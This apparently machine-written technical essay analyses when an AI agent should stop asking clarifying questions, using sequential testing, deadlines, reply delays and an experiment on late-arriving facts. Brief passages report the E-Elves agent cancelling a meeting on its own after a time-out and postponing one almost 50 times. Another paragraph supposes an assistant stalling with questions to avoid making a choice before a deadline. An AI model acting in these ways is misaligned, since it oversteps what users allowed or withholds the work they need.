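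The continuation region is a single interval. The payoff of each policy tree is a straight line in the belief, so the value of the best plan that asks at least once is a convex curve. When the agent is already certain, this curve lies below the line for acting at once, because a question would only waste the fee. The curve can therefore cross the line for acting on A only once, and the same holds for B. The continuation region lies between these two crossings.

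The thresholds stay constant because the agent's prospects depend only on its current belief. Suppose it has asked eight questions and its belief is back where it started. It can't recover the fees it has paid, the next reply has the same probabilities as the first, and no deadline is approaching, so the ninth question is worth asking if the first was. The thresholds would change if there were a deadline or if the person got more annoyed with each question.

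In the running example, with a fee of 3 and no limit on questions, the thresholds are 0.258 and 0.742. Just below the upper threshold, the best plan is to act on A after a reply of "A", ask again after a reply of "B", and act on B after two replies of "B". If the replies are "B" and then "A", which happens with probability 0.16, they cancel and the agent starts again from the same belief. The value W of this plan at belief p therefore satisfies W = 6.6p − 3 + 0.16W, where 6.6p − 3 combines the fees with the payoffs of the acts. The upper threshold is the belief at which W equals the value of acting on A, 30p − 20, which gives p = 0.742. The lower threshold follows by symmetry.

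The agent starts at 0.7, just inside the region. It follows the same plan as with two questions, except that it asks again when a "B" and an "A" cancel. That raises the value of the task from 1.78 to 1.93.

From an even prior, the best lead depends on c, the fee per question. A mistake leaves the agent 30 worse off than a correct act. The average loss from mistakes and fees is therefore 0.2 × 30 + c for a lead of one and 30/17 + 2.94c for a lead of two. These are equal when c is 2.18, and a lead of two is better when c is lower.

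| Lead required | Chance of error | Average questions | Fees for which this lead is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 2.18 to 4 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.94 | 0.68 to 2.18 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.85 | 0.19 to 0.68 |

Above a fee of 4, the agent should leave the task undone.

Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, worked out the best lead for every reliability and every ratio of loss to fee. An agent with an even prior should never take more than one sample if a mistake loses no more than 13 times the fee (the ratio in the running example is 10). At 100 times the fee, it should never wait for a lead of more than four, however reliable the samples are. A different prior changes how far the agent starts from its thresholds, but not the thresholds themselves.

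### Where replies stop behaving like samples

Those small numbers are convenient because a second reply from the same person is usually weaker evidence than the first. Suppose one person in ten has misunderstood the question and answers as if the other reading were true, and everyone also makes a random slip in one reply out of eight. A single reply is then right 80 percent of the time. An agent that treats the replies as independent calculates an error of 5.9 percent at a lead of two and 1.5 percent at a lead of three, but the true figures are 11.6 and 10.2 percent. From an even prior, no number of replies from this person can justify being more than 90 percent sure.

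Ebihara and colleagues point out that Wald needed independence only to guarantee that the test ends and to make the ratio easy to calculate. The error bounds hold without it, provided that the agent uses the correct joint probability of all the replies. Their own method trains a neural network to estimate the ratio while letting each sample depend on several earlier ones, and they tested it on classifying video. A similar model of a person's replies would keep the agent from becoming overconfident, but it can't make the replies more informative. If the agent in the example requires 95 percent certainty, a correct calculation will never let it stop, so it has to ask someone else or ask a different question.

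Chernoff's *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973) makes the same distinction between problems where an experiment can be repeated independently and problems like medical diagnosis, where repeating a test only helps correct experimental error. Asking a person what they meant is much closer to diagnosis.

Wald's test has only one kind of sample, so it doesn't cover an agent that can choose between different questions. In 1959 Chernoff proposed a rule for choosing among experiments, which treats the current best guess as true and picks the experiment with the highest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the alternative. If experiments have different costs, the rule divides each divergence by the cost. Suppose half the people who mean A would confirm some detail of the task, but only 5 percent of those who mean B would. The divergence of a question about that detail is 0.83 if A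 is true and 0.49 if B is true. If a mirror-image question about B is also available, an agent that leans towards A should ask about the detail typical of A.

Chernoff proved that the rule does about as well as possible when the cost of an experiment is tiny compared with the losses, which makes the number of experiments large. In his survey, he acknowledges that it has weaknesses when there are few experiments. The rule gives a guess based on a few observations as much weight as one based on many, and it can waste early experiments on uninformative choices. In simulations with error rates of about 5 percent, a rival method by Box and Hill did better. An agent that will ask only two or three questions stays in this early stage, so it would do better to compute the value of each short sequence of questions directly. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) shows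 that choosing among observations in this way is a POMDP, so the recursion from the previous section applies again.

Chernoff's original proof also required a condition on the divergences, roughly that every experiment helps to distinguish every pair of hypotheses. Real questions often don't meet this condition. For example, asking which file format someone wants may reveal nothing about which quarters they meant. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) modifies the rule to remove the condition.

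Wald's test has been extended to more than two hypotheses, but the extension's known guarantees are only asymptotic, and the exact theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz no longer applies. Adapting the questions to earlier answers also matters more in this case. With two hypotheses and a large, fixed number of samples, repeating the single best question reduces the error as fast as any adaptive choice. Nitinawarat and colleagues give an example with three hypotheses in which adapting reduces the error strictly faster.

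With several candidate rewards, the one hardest to distinguish from the truth determines how many questions the agent needs. This can waste questions because standard versions of the problem, including the one in *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing*, penalize every wrong conclusion equally, even though confusing two rewards that call for nearly the same action does almost no harm. The agent should choose among actions rather than among candidate rewards. Chernoff reports that Bessler extended the 1959 result to a choice among several actions.

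Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended the result to infinitely many hypotheses, which would suit a preference that varies by degrees, such as how long a report should be. The guarantee fails where two hypotheses meet, because no experiment can quickly distinguish values just on either side of the boundary. Later work restored the guarantee by assuming a zone in which both decisions are equally satisfactory. This assumption is natural for an agent choosing between a short and a long report, since either will do if the person's ideal length is midway between them.

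All of these tests assume that the truth stays fixed while the agent collects evidence. If the person may change their mind partway through, the problem becomes change-point detection, which Roda-Salichs and colleagues also describe. The standard method adds up the evidence for a change starting at each possible time and raises an alarm when the largest total passes a threshold. The average delay in detecting a change is about the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the divergence. With replies as informative as those in the running example and one false alarm per thousand replies, the delay is about eight replies, which is far too many for an agent that asks a few questions per project.

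The analogy fails altogether when the agent works on the task between questions. Nitinawarat and colleagues describe problems in which the decision maker's choices affect only the observations, not the state. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013) relaxes the assumption that observations are independent, but the agent still only observes until it stops. An agent that has built half a table under reading A has changed what remains to be done and how much it would lose by switching to reading B. The person may also see the unfinished table and answer differently. Two agents that have received the same replies can then have different best actions, so no pair of limits on the evidence can be right for both. The state must again include the physical situation.

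## How a deadline changes the stopping thresholds

Without a deadline, the thresholds at which an agent should stop asking stay fixed. As a deadline approaches, the agent has less time to use what it learns. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu add a random deadline to Wald's problem and prove that, under two conditions, the upper and lower thresholds move towards each other as time passes. Near the deadline, the agent should therefore stop asking at a lower level of certainty than it would have required earlier.

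### The costs of stopping and continuing

The agent in this model must choose between two hypotheses and receives one observation per step. It knows the probability distribution of the deadline D but not when D will fall, and the task ends at the deadline. A wrong choice carries a penalty of 1, which sets the unit for the other penalties. Each step adds a penalty of c, and missing the deadline adds d. An agent that chooses at time τ, before the deadline, loses cτ, plus 1 if it chooses wrongly, and it loses cD + d if it has not chosen by the deadline.

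Let p be the agent's belief that hypothesis 1 is true. Stopping at time t has an expected cost of

ct + min(p, 1 − p)

because the agent picks the likelier hypothesis and is wrong with the remaining probability. Plotted against p, this cost has the shape of a tent with its peak at p = 1/2.

The cost of continuing, Q(t, p), is the expected cost of the best plan that takes at least one more observation. Let h be the hazard, the chance that the deadline strikes at the next step if it hasn't struck yet. Then

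Q(t, p) = h × [c(t + 1) + d] + (1 − h) × E[V(t + 1, p′)]

where p′ is the belief after the next observation and V is the lower of the costs of stopping and continuing at that point. The continuation region at time t contains every belief for which Q(t, p) is no higher than the cost of stopping.

### Why the region narrows

The region is a single interval for much the same reason as in Wald's problem. The graph of Q is concave and lies above the tent at both ends, where another step only adds c + hd to the expected cost. It can therefore fall below the tent only on a single interval around p = 1/2.

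To see why the interval shrinks, compare an agent at time t with an agent that has the same belief at time t + 1. The earlier agent can copy the later agent's best plan and carry out every part of it one step sooner. This saves c, and the deadline is also one step further away. If the hazard never falls over time, the earlier agent is at least as likely to survive each step of the plan. Surviving is no worse than missing the deadline, because a survivor can stop and choose at an expected cost of at most 1/2, while a missed deadline costs d. This is where the proof needs d to be at least 1/2. The result is

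Q(t, p) ≤ Q(t + 1, p) − c.

From one step to the next, the cost of continuing rises by at least c, while the cost of stopping rises by exactly c. So if continuing is worthwhile at some belief at time t + 1, it is also worthwhile at that belief at time t.

Frazier and Yu state their condition on the deadline D in their discussion. They require that P(D > t + u | D > t), the chance that a deadline that hasn't arrived by step t also doesn't arrive in the next u steps, never increases with t. Fixed, uniform, normal and exponential deadlines all meet this condition. The paper also lists gamma distributions, but those with a shape parameter below 1 have a falling hazard rate and don't meet it.

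The continuation region can also vanish. From time t, continuing adds at least c + hd to the cost and stopping adds at most 1/2, so the region is empty once c + hd exceeds 1/2. This always happens with a fixed deadline, because the hazard h is 1 at the last step. Frazier and Yu conclude that the region eventually vanishes for any deadline that is certain to come, but their proof assumes that h approaches 1. A deadline with a constant hazard of 1 percent per step, for example, is certain to come, but h never rises and the region never changes. The theorem about narrowing still holds, because it allows the region to stay the same.

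### Questions that may come too late

The running example shows how much the hazard matters. Suppose each question takes one period, and the task may lapse before the reply arrives. If it lapses, the agent earns nothing and has still paid the fee of 3. Replies are right 80 percent of the time, there is no limit on questions, and acting takes no time. The table gives the beliefs in A for which asking is best.

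| Chance of a lapse before the reply | Ask if this chance stays constant | Ask if it rises by 5 points each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.258 to 0.742 | 0.262 to 0.738 |
| 5% | 0.275 to 0.725 | 0.279 to 0.721 |
| 10% | 0.292 to 0.708 | 0.295 to 0.705 |
| 15% | 0.307 to 0.693 | 0.310 to 0.690 |
| 20% | 0.320 to 0.680 | 0.324 to 0.676 |
| 25% | never | never |

If the chance of a lapse starts at 0 and rises by 5 percentage points each period, an agent with a belief of 0.7 should ask in any of the first three periods but act on A from the fourth. By the sixth period, the agent has no reason to ask, whatever its belief. Even at p = 1/2, where a reply is worth 4, a 25 percent chance of a lapse lowers that value to 3, which only covers the fee.

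An agent with no time for another question can act with less certainty, but it should still leave the task undone if its belief is between 1/3 and 2/3.

The theorem also still applies to this example because the agent can leave the task undone. A mistake leaves the agent 30 worse off than a correct act, and a missed deadline leaves it 10 worse off, so d is 1/3 in Frazier and Yu's units. That is lower than the theorem assumes, but the proof only needs the expected loss from stopping to be no greater than the loss from missing the deadline. The agent can always give up, so its expected loss from stopping never exceeds 1/3.

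### When the conditions fail

If the agent must choose one of the hypotheses and d is below 1/2, it may prefer to miss the deadline. Suppose the deadline is fixed, d is 0.2, c is 0.05, and the observations contain no information. With five steps left, the expected loss from waiting for the deadline is 5 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.45, so the agent waits only if its belief is between 0.45 and 0.55. With one step left, the expected loss is 0.25, and the agent waits at any belief between 0.25 and 0.75. The waiting region widens as the deadline approaches, even though the agent learns nothing. An assistant that loses less by missing a deadline than by making an uncertain choice has the same incentive, and may keep asking questions just to reach the deadline without choosing.

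The asking region can also widen over time if the hazard falls. Suppose a client will cancel the task at a meeting this period with probability 0.5, and will never cancel it after that. At a belief of 0.7, asking before the meeting has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4.93 − 3 = −0.53, so the agent should act on A at once for an expected payoff of 1. An agent that starts the same task after the meeting with the same belief should ask, because asking then has an expected payoff of 4.93 − 3 = 1.93.

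Frazier and Yu mention deadlines with two likely dates as an exception, but a falling hazard can also arise when the agent doesn't know how patient the client is. Suppose half of all clients have a 40 percent chance of cancelling in each period and the other half never cancel. The agent's estimate of the chance that its client will cancel in the next period starts at 20 percent. It falls to 15 percent after one period without a cancellation and 11 percent after two, because a client who hasn't cancelled is more likely to be a patient one. Real deadlines may often work this way, and when they do, the agent can have more reason to ask later than at the start.

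### How quickly the thresholds fall

Frazier and Yu used very weak evidence in their simulations. Each observation is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is 0.45 under one hypothesis and 0.55 under the other, so a single observation changes the odds by a factor of only 1.22. They set c to 0.001 and d to 2, and gave the deadline a gamma distribution with a mean of 40 steps and a standard deviation of 1. They worked backward from step 60 on a grid of 1,000 beliefs.

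With a fixed deadline, the thresholds move smoothly toward each other and meet at the last opportunity to choose. Just before that, the agent should continue only if p is in a small window around 1/2. When p is between 0.5 and 0.55, one final observation reduces the chance of error by 0.55 − p. At higher values of p, it gives no reduction. The reduction has to exceed the cost of 0.001, so by symmetry the window runs from 0.451 to 0.549.

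Making the deadline less certain narrows the region and brings the narrowing forward, because the deadline now threatens earlier steps too. The agent decides sooner and makes more mistakes, even though it has the same amount of time on average. Moving the average deadline from step 40 to step 30 or 25 shifts the thresholds earlier. A higher cost per step narrows the region throughout. (The paper's discussion gives the opposite effect for this cost, which looks like a slip.)

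The penalty for missing the deadline has a limited effect on the stopping thresholds. Frazier and Yu varied it from 0.5 to 1,000, but the thresholds shift only in proportion to its logarithm, because the tail of the deadline's gamma distribution falls almost exponentially. An agent that knows the deadline fairly precisely can avoid even a huge penalty by finishing a little earlier.

Replies from people are usually much stronger evidence than these observations. In the running example, with a fixed deadline and no risk of earlier cancellation, the upper threshold is 0.742 while there is time for at least two questions and drops to 0.722 when there is time for only one. A known deadline therefore barely affects the thresholds until the last question or two, whereas a risk of cancellation in every period affects them from the start.

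Experiments with people show a similar trade of accuracy for speed. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. In one condition they had 1.4 seconds to answer, and a late answer lost them ten times as much as a wrong one. Their median response time fell from 1.19 seconds without a deadline to 0.70 seconds with one, and their accuracy fell from 86.8 to 77.8 percent.

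Those averages don't show that the thresholds fell during each trial, since a lower but constant threshold would also produce faster and less accurate answers. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) used a task that let researchers read each participant's threshold directly from the displayed evidence. Most participants lowered their thresholds over time, but the decline didn't have the optimal shape. The paper also cites a study in which constant thresholds described most participants' behavior better.

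### When the deadline is itself evidence

The theorem assumes that the deadline is unrelated to the question the agent is trying to settle. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the two are linked. An observer receives a noisy signal about whether a reward is positive or negative, and can claim the reward until it disappears. Positive rewards tend to disappear sooner. One application is hiring, where a strong candidate is likely to accept another offer soon, so being available after several weeks is itself evidence that a candidate is weak.

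In one example, the reward is either good (1) or bad (−1), and the process runs from time 0 to time 1. A good reward is still available at time t with probability e^(−t), and a bad one with probability e^(−0.4t). Campbell and colleagues computed how sure the observer must be, judging by the signal alone, before claiming the reward. This threshold rises for most of the interval, so the observer seems to need more certainty as time passes, contrary to Frazier and Yu's result. It then drops steeply towards 0.646 at the end.

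Most of the conflict comes from leaving out the evidence that the reward's survival provides. By time 1, that evidence has multiplied the odds that the reward is good by e^(−0.6), or 0.55. A probability of 0.646 from the signal alone therefore becomes exactly 0.5 when survival is included, which is the break-even point between a gain of 1 and a loss of 1. Campbell and colleagues prove that, once the odds include survival, the threshold never rises if the survival probabilities meet certain conditions, as they do in this example.

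An agent with an ambiguous instruction may be in the same position. Suppose reading A refers to an urgent report, so the client would cancel with probability 0.4 per period if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. After one period without a cancellation, the belief in A falls from 0.7 to 0.42/0.69 = 0.61. The expected payoff of acting on A falls from 1 to −1.7, even though nobody has answered a question. An agent that ignored the missing cancellation would still act on A.

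### When only the deadline counts

The thresholds also depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, consider a statistician who wants to reject a default hypothesis and may check the data after every observation. The chance of ever rejecting the default when it is true must not exceed a limit α, such as 5 percent. They describe the test as a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1, bets against the default at odds that would be fair if it were true, and rejects it when the wealth reaches 1/α. With α at 5 percent, the wealth must reach 20, and the chance of this ever happening when the default is true is at most 1 in 20.

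Suppose the only aim is to maximize the chance of rejecting a false default by step T. Clerico and colleagues show that the best procedure follows an ordinary test with a fixed sample of T observations. The gambler's wealth tracks the probability, calculated as if the default were true, that the full sample will end in a rejection. The procedure can reject early only if the observations so far guarantee that result, or very nearly do. With Gaussian observations this never happens before step T, because the remaining observations could always be extreme enough to reverse the result.

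With yes-or-no observations, early rejection is possible but comes late. For example, when the probability of a success is 0.4 under the default and 0.6 under the alternative, α is 5 percent and T is 10, the test rejects the default for every sequence with at least eight successes and for 106 of the 120 sequences with exactly seven. It can't reject before the seventh observation, even if the first six are all successes.

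This differs from Frazier and Yu's result because observations here carry no penalty and a rejection at step 3 is worth no more than one at step T. With a fixed deadline and no penalty per step, their agent would have no reason to stop early either, since more evidence can't make its choice worse. An assistant told only to finish by Friday, with at most a 5 percent chance of error, has no reason to finish on Tuesday or to ask the human fewer questions. It will save time and interruptions only if its objective penalizes using them.

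Clerico and colleagues also consider a reward for rejecting the default that decays exponentially with time. Their approximate solution bets more aggressively and tends to reject sooner, but it may go broke and never reject the default, even when the default is false. For Gaussian observations with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 under the default and 0.25 under the alternative, this can happen whenever the time scale of the decay is shorter than 32 steps.

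Thresholds can even rise towards a deadline if the agent may stop early for only one of the two conclusions. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) analyses this case, with a delay penalty that applies only when that conclusion is true. An agent that may act on A at any time but may give up only at the deadline faces a similar choice. When the penalty for errors is small compared with the penalty for delay, the required evidence starts low and rises, because an early decision saves more time than a late one. When the penalty for errors is larger, the required evidence starts high and falls. If the last sample comes with a constant probability at each step, the agent uses one constant threshold until then and a different one for its final decision.

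### Reward per unit of time

An agent with a queue of tasks may care more about its total payoff over a month than its payoff on any one task. *Reward-Rate Maximization in Sequential Identification under a Stochastic Deadline* (Dayanik and Yu, 2013) studies an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and maximizes its expected reward divided by the expected time per decision. Each decision takes a fixed number of periods on top of the time spent gathering evidence. The deadline has a constant hazard.

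Dayanik and Yu prove that this problem is equivalent to minimizing the expected loss on a single decision with a particular cost per period. That cost is the highest reward rate the agent can achieve, because the agent gives up that much by spending another period on the current task. The rate isn't known in advance, but the agent can find it quickly by testing trial costs and halving the range of possible values each time. If the best policy at a trial cost earns more than the total cost of the time it uses, the true rate is higher than the trial cost, and if it earns less, the true rate is lower.

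The running example without a deadline shows the effect. With unlimited questions, a task is worth 1.93 and takes 1.64 questions on average. If each question takes one period and the rest of the task takes one more, the agent earns 1.93/2.64 = 0.73 per period by asking and 1 per period by acting at once, so it should act at once. If the rest of the task takes ten periods, the agent earns 1.93/11.64 = 0.17 per period by asking and 0.10 by acting at once, so it should ask. Questions take a smaller share of the total time when the rest of the task is longer.

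The thresholds in Dayanik and Yu's model don't change during a task because the hazard is constant. They depend on the agent's belief at the start of each task, but wouldn't if the cost per period were fixed in advance. An agent whose tasks usually start out ambiguous earns less reward per period, so it gives up less by taking time to ask and should gather more evidence before acting. Two agents with the same belief halfway through a task can therefore be right to make different choices about asking again if one usually gets clearer instructions.

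## How the value of an answer falls as the deadline nears

In Frazier and Yu's model, every observation arrives one step after the agent decides to collect it. But a person may answer in a minute or not until tomorrow, so the later the agent asks, the lower the chance that a reply comes in time. Delay can also do harm in itself, and by the time an answer arrives, the agent may have done work that it can't undo. Short formulas describe late replies and the harm from delay. How much the work already done reduces the value of an answer depends on the task, and researchers have begun to measure this in agents built on language models.

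### When the reply may come too late

Suppose the agent asks one question, pays the fee at once and then waits. In each period the human replies with probability a, however long they have been silent. There are n periods left, and the agent can still act at the end of the last one, using its best guess if no reply has come. Let D be the payoff with the answer minus the payoff from the guess. In the running example, D is 9 if the answer is certain to be right.

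The human stays silent for all n periods with probability (1 − a)^n. Compared with acting at once, asking therefore gains

[1 − (1 − a)^n] × D − fee.

With a = 0.2, the chance of a reply is 20 percent if one period remains and 36 percent if two remain. The expected benefit of asking is 1.8 in the first case and 3.24 in the second. The fee is 3, so asking is worthwhile only if at least two periods remain.

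The agent has to ask earlier when the human replies more slowly or the answer is less useful. If the human replies with probability 0.05 per period, the agent needs at least eight periods left. The hasty human, who is right 80 percent of the time, gives an answer worth only 3.4. At a reply rate of 0.2, the agent should ask that person only if at least ten periods remain.

When n periods remain, delaying the question by one period lowers the value of asking by a × (1 − a)^(n−1) × D. In the example, this loss is 0.24 with ten periods left and 1.44 with two. The value of asking therefore stays fairly level while the deadline is far away and drops steeply just before it.

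The agent also needs time to use the answer. If finishing the task takes m periods after the reply, the formula applies with n − m in place of n. An agent that needs two periods for the reply and four for the work should ask at least six periods before the deadline.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) gives a more general formula that allows any distribution of reply times, a growing penalty for waiting, and an answer whose quality changes. Its main example is E-Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group a software agent called Friday to handle their meetings. An early version of Friday asked its user what to do and acted on its own if five minutes passed without a reply. After one time-out, it wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

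Users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations but an hour on a handheld computer. If the chance of a reply is the same at every moment, 63 percent of workstation replies arrive within five minutes, compared with 8 percent of handheld replies.

Friday could also allow more time for a reply by postponing the meeting. According to *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, this helps most when the chance of a prompt reply is neither very low nor very high. The simple formula gives the same pattern, since an extra period adds a × (1 − a)^n × D, which is zero if the human never replies or always replies in the first period. But postponing also inconveniences everyone else. One Friday agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it had learned a rule that ignored this inconvenience.

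### When waiting is costly

Now suppose that each period of waiting costs w, including the period in which the reply arrives. Let G(n) be the expected gain from an outstanding question with n periods left, not counting the fee. Then G(0) = 0 and

G(n) = aD − w + (1 − a) × G(n − 1).

Each period the agent spends waiting adds aD − w on average, and the agent is still waiting in period j with probability (1 − a)^(j−1). Adding up the n terms and subtracting the fee gives the net gain from asking:

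[1 − (1 − a)^n] × (D − w/a) − fee.

With unlimited time this becomes D − w/a − fee, the simple rule that subtracts the expected cost of waiting and the fee from D. The deadline reduces D − w/a but not the fee, because the agent pays the fee whether or not a reply comes.

If w is 0.6, D − w/a falls from 9 to 6. The expected benefit of asking is then 2.93 with three periods left, just short of the fee, and 3.54 with four, so the agent should ask only if at least four periods remain. If w is 1.2 or more, asking is not worth the fee however much time is left.

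Once the agent has asked, it should keep waiting as long as aD exceeds w, because it can't recover the fee and its chance of a reply in the next period hasn't changed. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* reaches the same conclusion for a constant reply rate and a waiting cost that doesn't accelerate. If the cost does accelerate, as when a room fills with people waiting for a decision, the agent may have to stop waiting and decide for itself.

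Discounting needs a separate calculation because it also shrinks the payoff from the fallback act. Suppose payoffs lose 10 percent of their value with each period, and let H(n) be the expected payoff of an agent that has asked and has n periods left. Then H(0) = 1, the value of acting on A, and

H(n) = 0.9 × [0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × H(n − 1)].

H(n) is 2.52, 3.61 and 4.40 for one, two and three periods. Acting at once earns 1, so the fee of 3 is justified only if H(n) exceeds 4, which requires at least three periods.

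| Periods left | Net gain, free waiting | Net gain, w = 0.6 | Net gain, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | −1.80 | −1.48 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.84 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 1.39 | −0.07 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 1.03 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 5.03 | 2.36 | 2.23 |

The discount reduces the agent's expected earnings by less than the delay cost does when time is short, and by more when time is plentiful. It removes a tenth of those earnings each period, which is 0.28 in the last period and about 0.71 far from the deadline.

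Delay can also change the fallback act. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes Protos, a program that decides how long to keep calculating a diagnosis before it recommends a treatment. The value of each combination of illness and treatment falls at its own rate, by a fixed amount or a fixed proportion per second. In one case, the benefit of a risky treatment for a severe breathing problem fell quickly. The longer Protos calculated, the more probable that diagnosis had to be for it to recommend the treatment. Protos stopped calculating after 20 seconds, or after 40 when the benefit fell more slowly.

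The running example behaves similarly if the payoff for correct work falls by 1 per period while a mistake still loses 20. Acting on A is worth 0.3 after one period and −0.4 after two, so by then the agent should leave the task undone rather than guess. An answer that is certain to be correct is worth 9 at the start, 8.7 after one period and 8 after two. Its value falls slowly at first because delay also lowers the value of guessing.

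An answer can become more valuable over time without giving the agent a reason to wait. If the loss from a mistake grows from 20 to 25 while correct work still earns 10, the guess becomes worthless and the answer's value rises from 9 to 10. But an agent that asks earns 10 minus the fee in both cases.

### Why the best time is now or never

An agent that plans to ask s periods from now can instead ask now and carry out the rest of its plan s periods early. The fee and the chance of a reply after any given wait stay the same, but the agent saves s periods of delay cost and has s extra periods before the deadline, which it need not use. Asking now is therefore at least as good as asking later, so the agent only has to compare asking now with never asking.

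In the running example with free waiting, asking the question gains 5.03 with ten periods left, 4.79 with nine and 3.05 with five, but loses 1.20 with one left. An agent that asks its first question halfway through a task should have asked it at the start if nothing has changed since then.

This argument works for any distribution of reply delays that doesn't depend on when the agent asks. Even if the human is away until Monday, the agent usually has no reason to wait. If the question stays open and the fee is the same today as later, the human will answer an early message no later than a late one. A phone call is different because an unanswered call doesn't stay open.

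The argument also depends on the fee not shrinking with time. Suppose the client pays on the deadline however early the work is finished, but the fee for asking counts for 10 percent less with each period the agent waits. If the answer is still worth 9 in today's terms, asking with ten periods left gains 5.03, with nine left 5.09 and with eight left 5.06, so an agent with ten periods left should wait one period and then ask. If payoffs and fees are both discounted at the same rate according to when they occur, now or never is again the best rule.

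### What can make it worth waiting to ask

The fee for asking may also fall for other reasons. Suppose the agent will meet the human in two periods, when the fee for a question will be 1 instead of 3. If waiting has no fee and the reply rate is unchanged, the agent should wait for the meeting when at least five periods remain. With four left, it should ask now, because asking gains 2.31 and waiting gains 2.24. Waiting can also be worthwhile if it lets the agent combine questions. With ten periods left, delaying a question by one period loses 0.24, but a 50% chance that another necessary question can share the same interruption saves 1.5 on average.

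The human may also give a better answer later. As a meeting approached, people in E-Elves could say more accurately whether they would be on time, so Friday sometimes did better to wait when the meeting was far off. Suppose the human in the running example is right 80 percent of the time now but will be certain in two periods. With ten periods left, asking now gains 0.03, and waiting to ask gains 4.49. A person who can't yet say what they want from a report may be able to once they have seen a draft.

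The answer may also arrive without the agent asking, as with the forwarded email that raised the value of waiting from 7 to 8.5, or the agent may find it first through its own search. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) studies an agent that chooses between a known reward and one that it learns about from noisy observations, and that must move to claim either. In the simulations, delay was optimal most often when the two rewards were hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting was small.

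Free information can justify waiting for only so long. After j observations with standard deviation σ, one more can improve the expected reward by at most σ/√(2πj(j + 1)), which shrinks as j grows. If σ is 10, waiting subtracts 0.6 from the reward per observation and claiming a reward subtracts nothing, no observation after the seventh can justify the wait. An agent waiting for incoming email to clarify what the human wants could use the same reasoning to set a date to stop waiting and ask.

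### Work the agent can't take back

So far the agent has done nothing while time passes. If it works on its best guess instead, an answer may come too late to change part of the result. Gulati and colleagues propose a simple bound on what an answer is worth at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

V(0) is the answer's value at the start, and C(t) is the share of work committed by time t. In the running example, V(0) = 9 and the fee is 3, so the bound rules out asking once two thirds of the work is committed.

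The paper defines C(t) as the fraction of the actions taken so far that depend on the missing fact. If the agent's first action depends on the fact, C is already 1 after that action, and the bound implies that the answer is worthless even if 29 actions remain. The bound makes better sense if C(t) is a share of the whole task. Gulati and colleagues never measured C(t), so their experiments don't test the bound directly.

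The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo committed work, which is often untrue of files and code. Suppose the agent has worked on A, hasn't delivered anything, and would lose R by starting again under B. If the answer is "B", it can redo the work and earn 10 − R, or abandon the task and earn 0. Either is better than delivering the wrong result and losing 20. The answer is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 if redoing the work is free, and its value falls to 6 when R reaches 10. It stays at 6 for larger R because the agent can still abandon the task. The answer becomes worthless only after the agent has sent the wrong report or done something else it can't reverse.

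An answer that comes too late to save the task may still be worth the fee because it prevents harm. In this example, asking just before delivery gains 3 if the human replies at once. An agent should be especially reluctant to skip a question before an irreversible step, even if it has missed the best time to ask.

Gulati and colleagues predicted that the value of an answer would fall at different rates for different kinds of missing information. They expected it to fall fastest for a missing goal, such as the format of the result, because the goal affects nearly everything the agent does. A missing input, such as the location of a data file, affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it by exploring. They expected an answer about a missing constraint, such as a date range, to lose value with delay because the agent would have to reconcile finished work with the new rule.

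### What happens when the missing fact arrives late

To test these predictions, Gulati and colleagues took 84 task variants from LHAW, a collection of tasks from which other researchers had removed information. The variants come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, a message that appeared to come from the user supplied the missing fact after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions that the same model usually needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agent had the full instructions from the start or never received the fact. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2.

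The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark and missing fact | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
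| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

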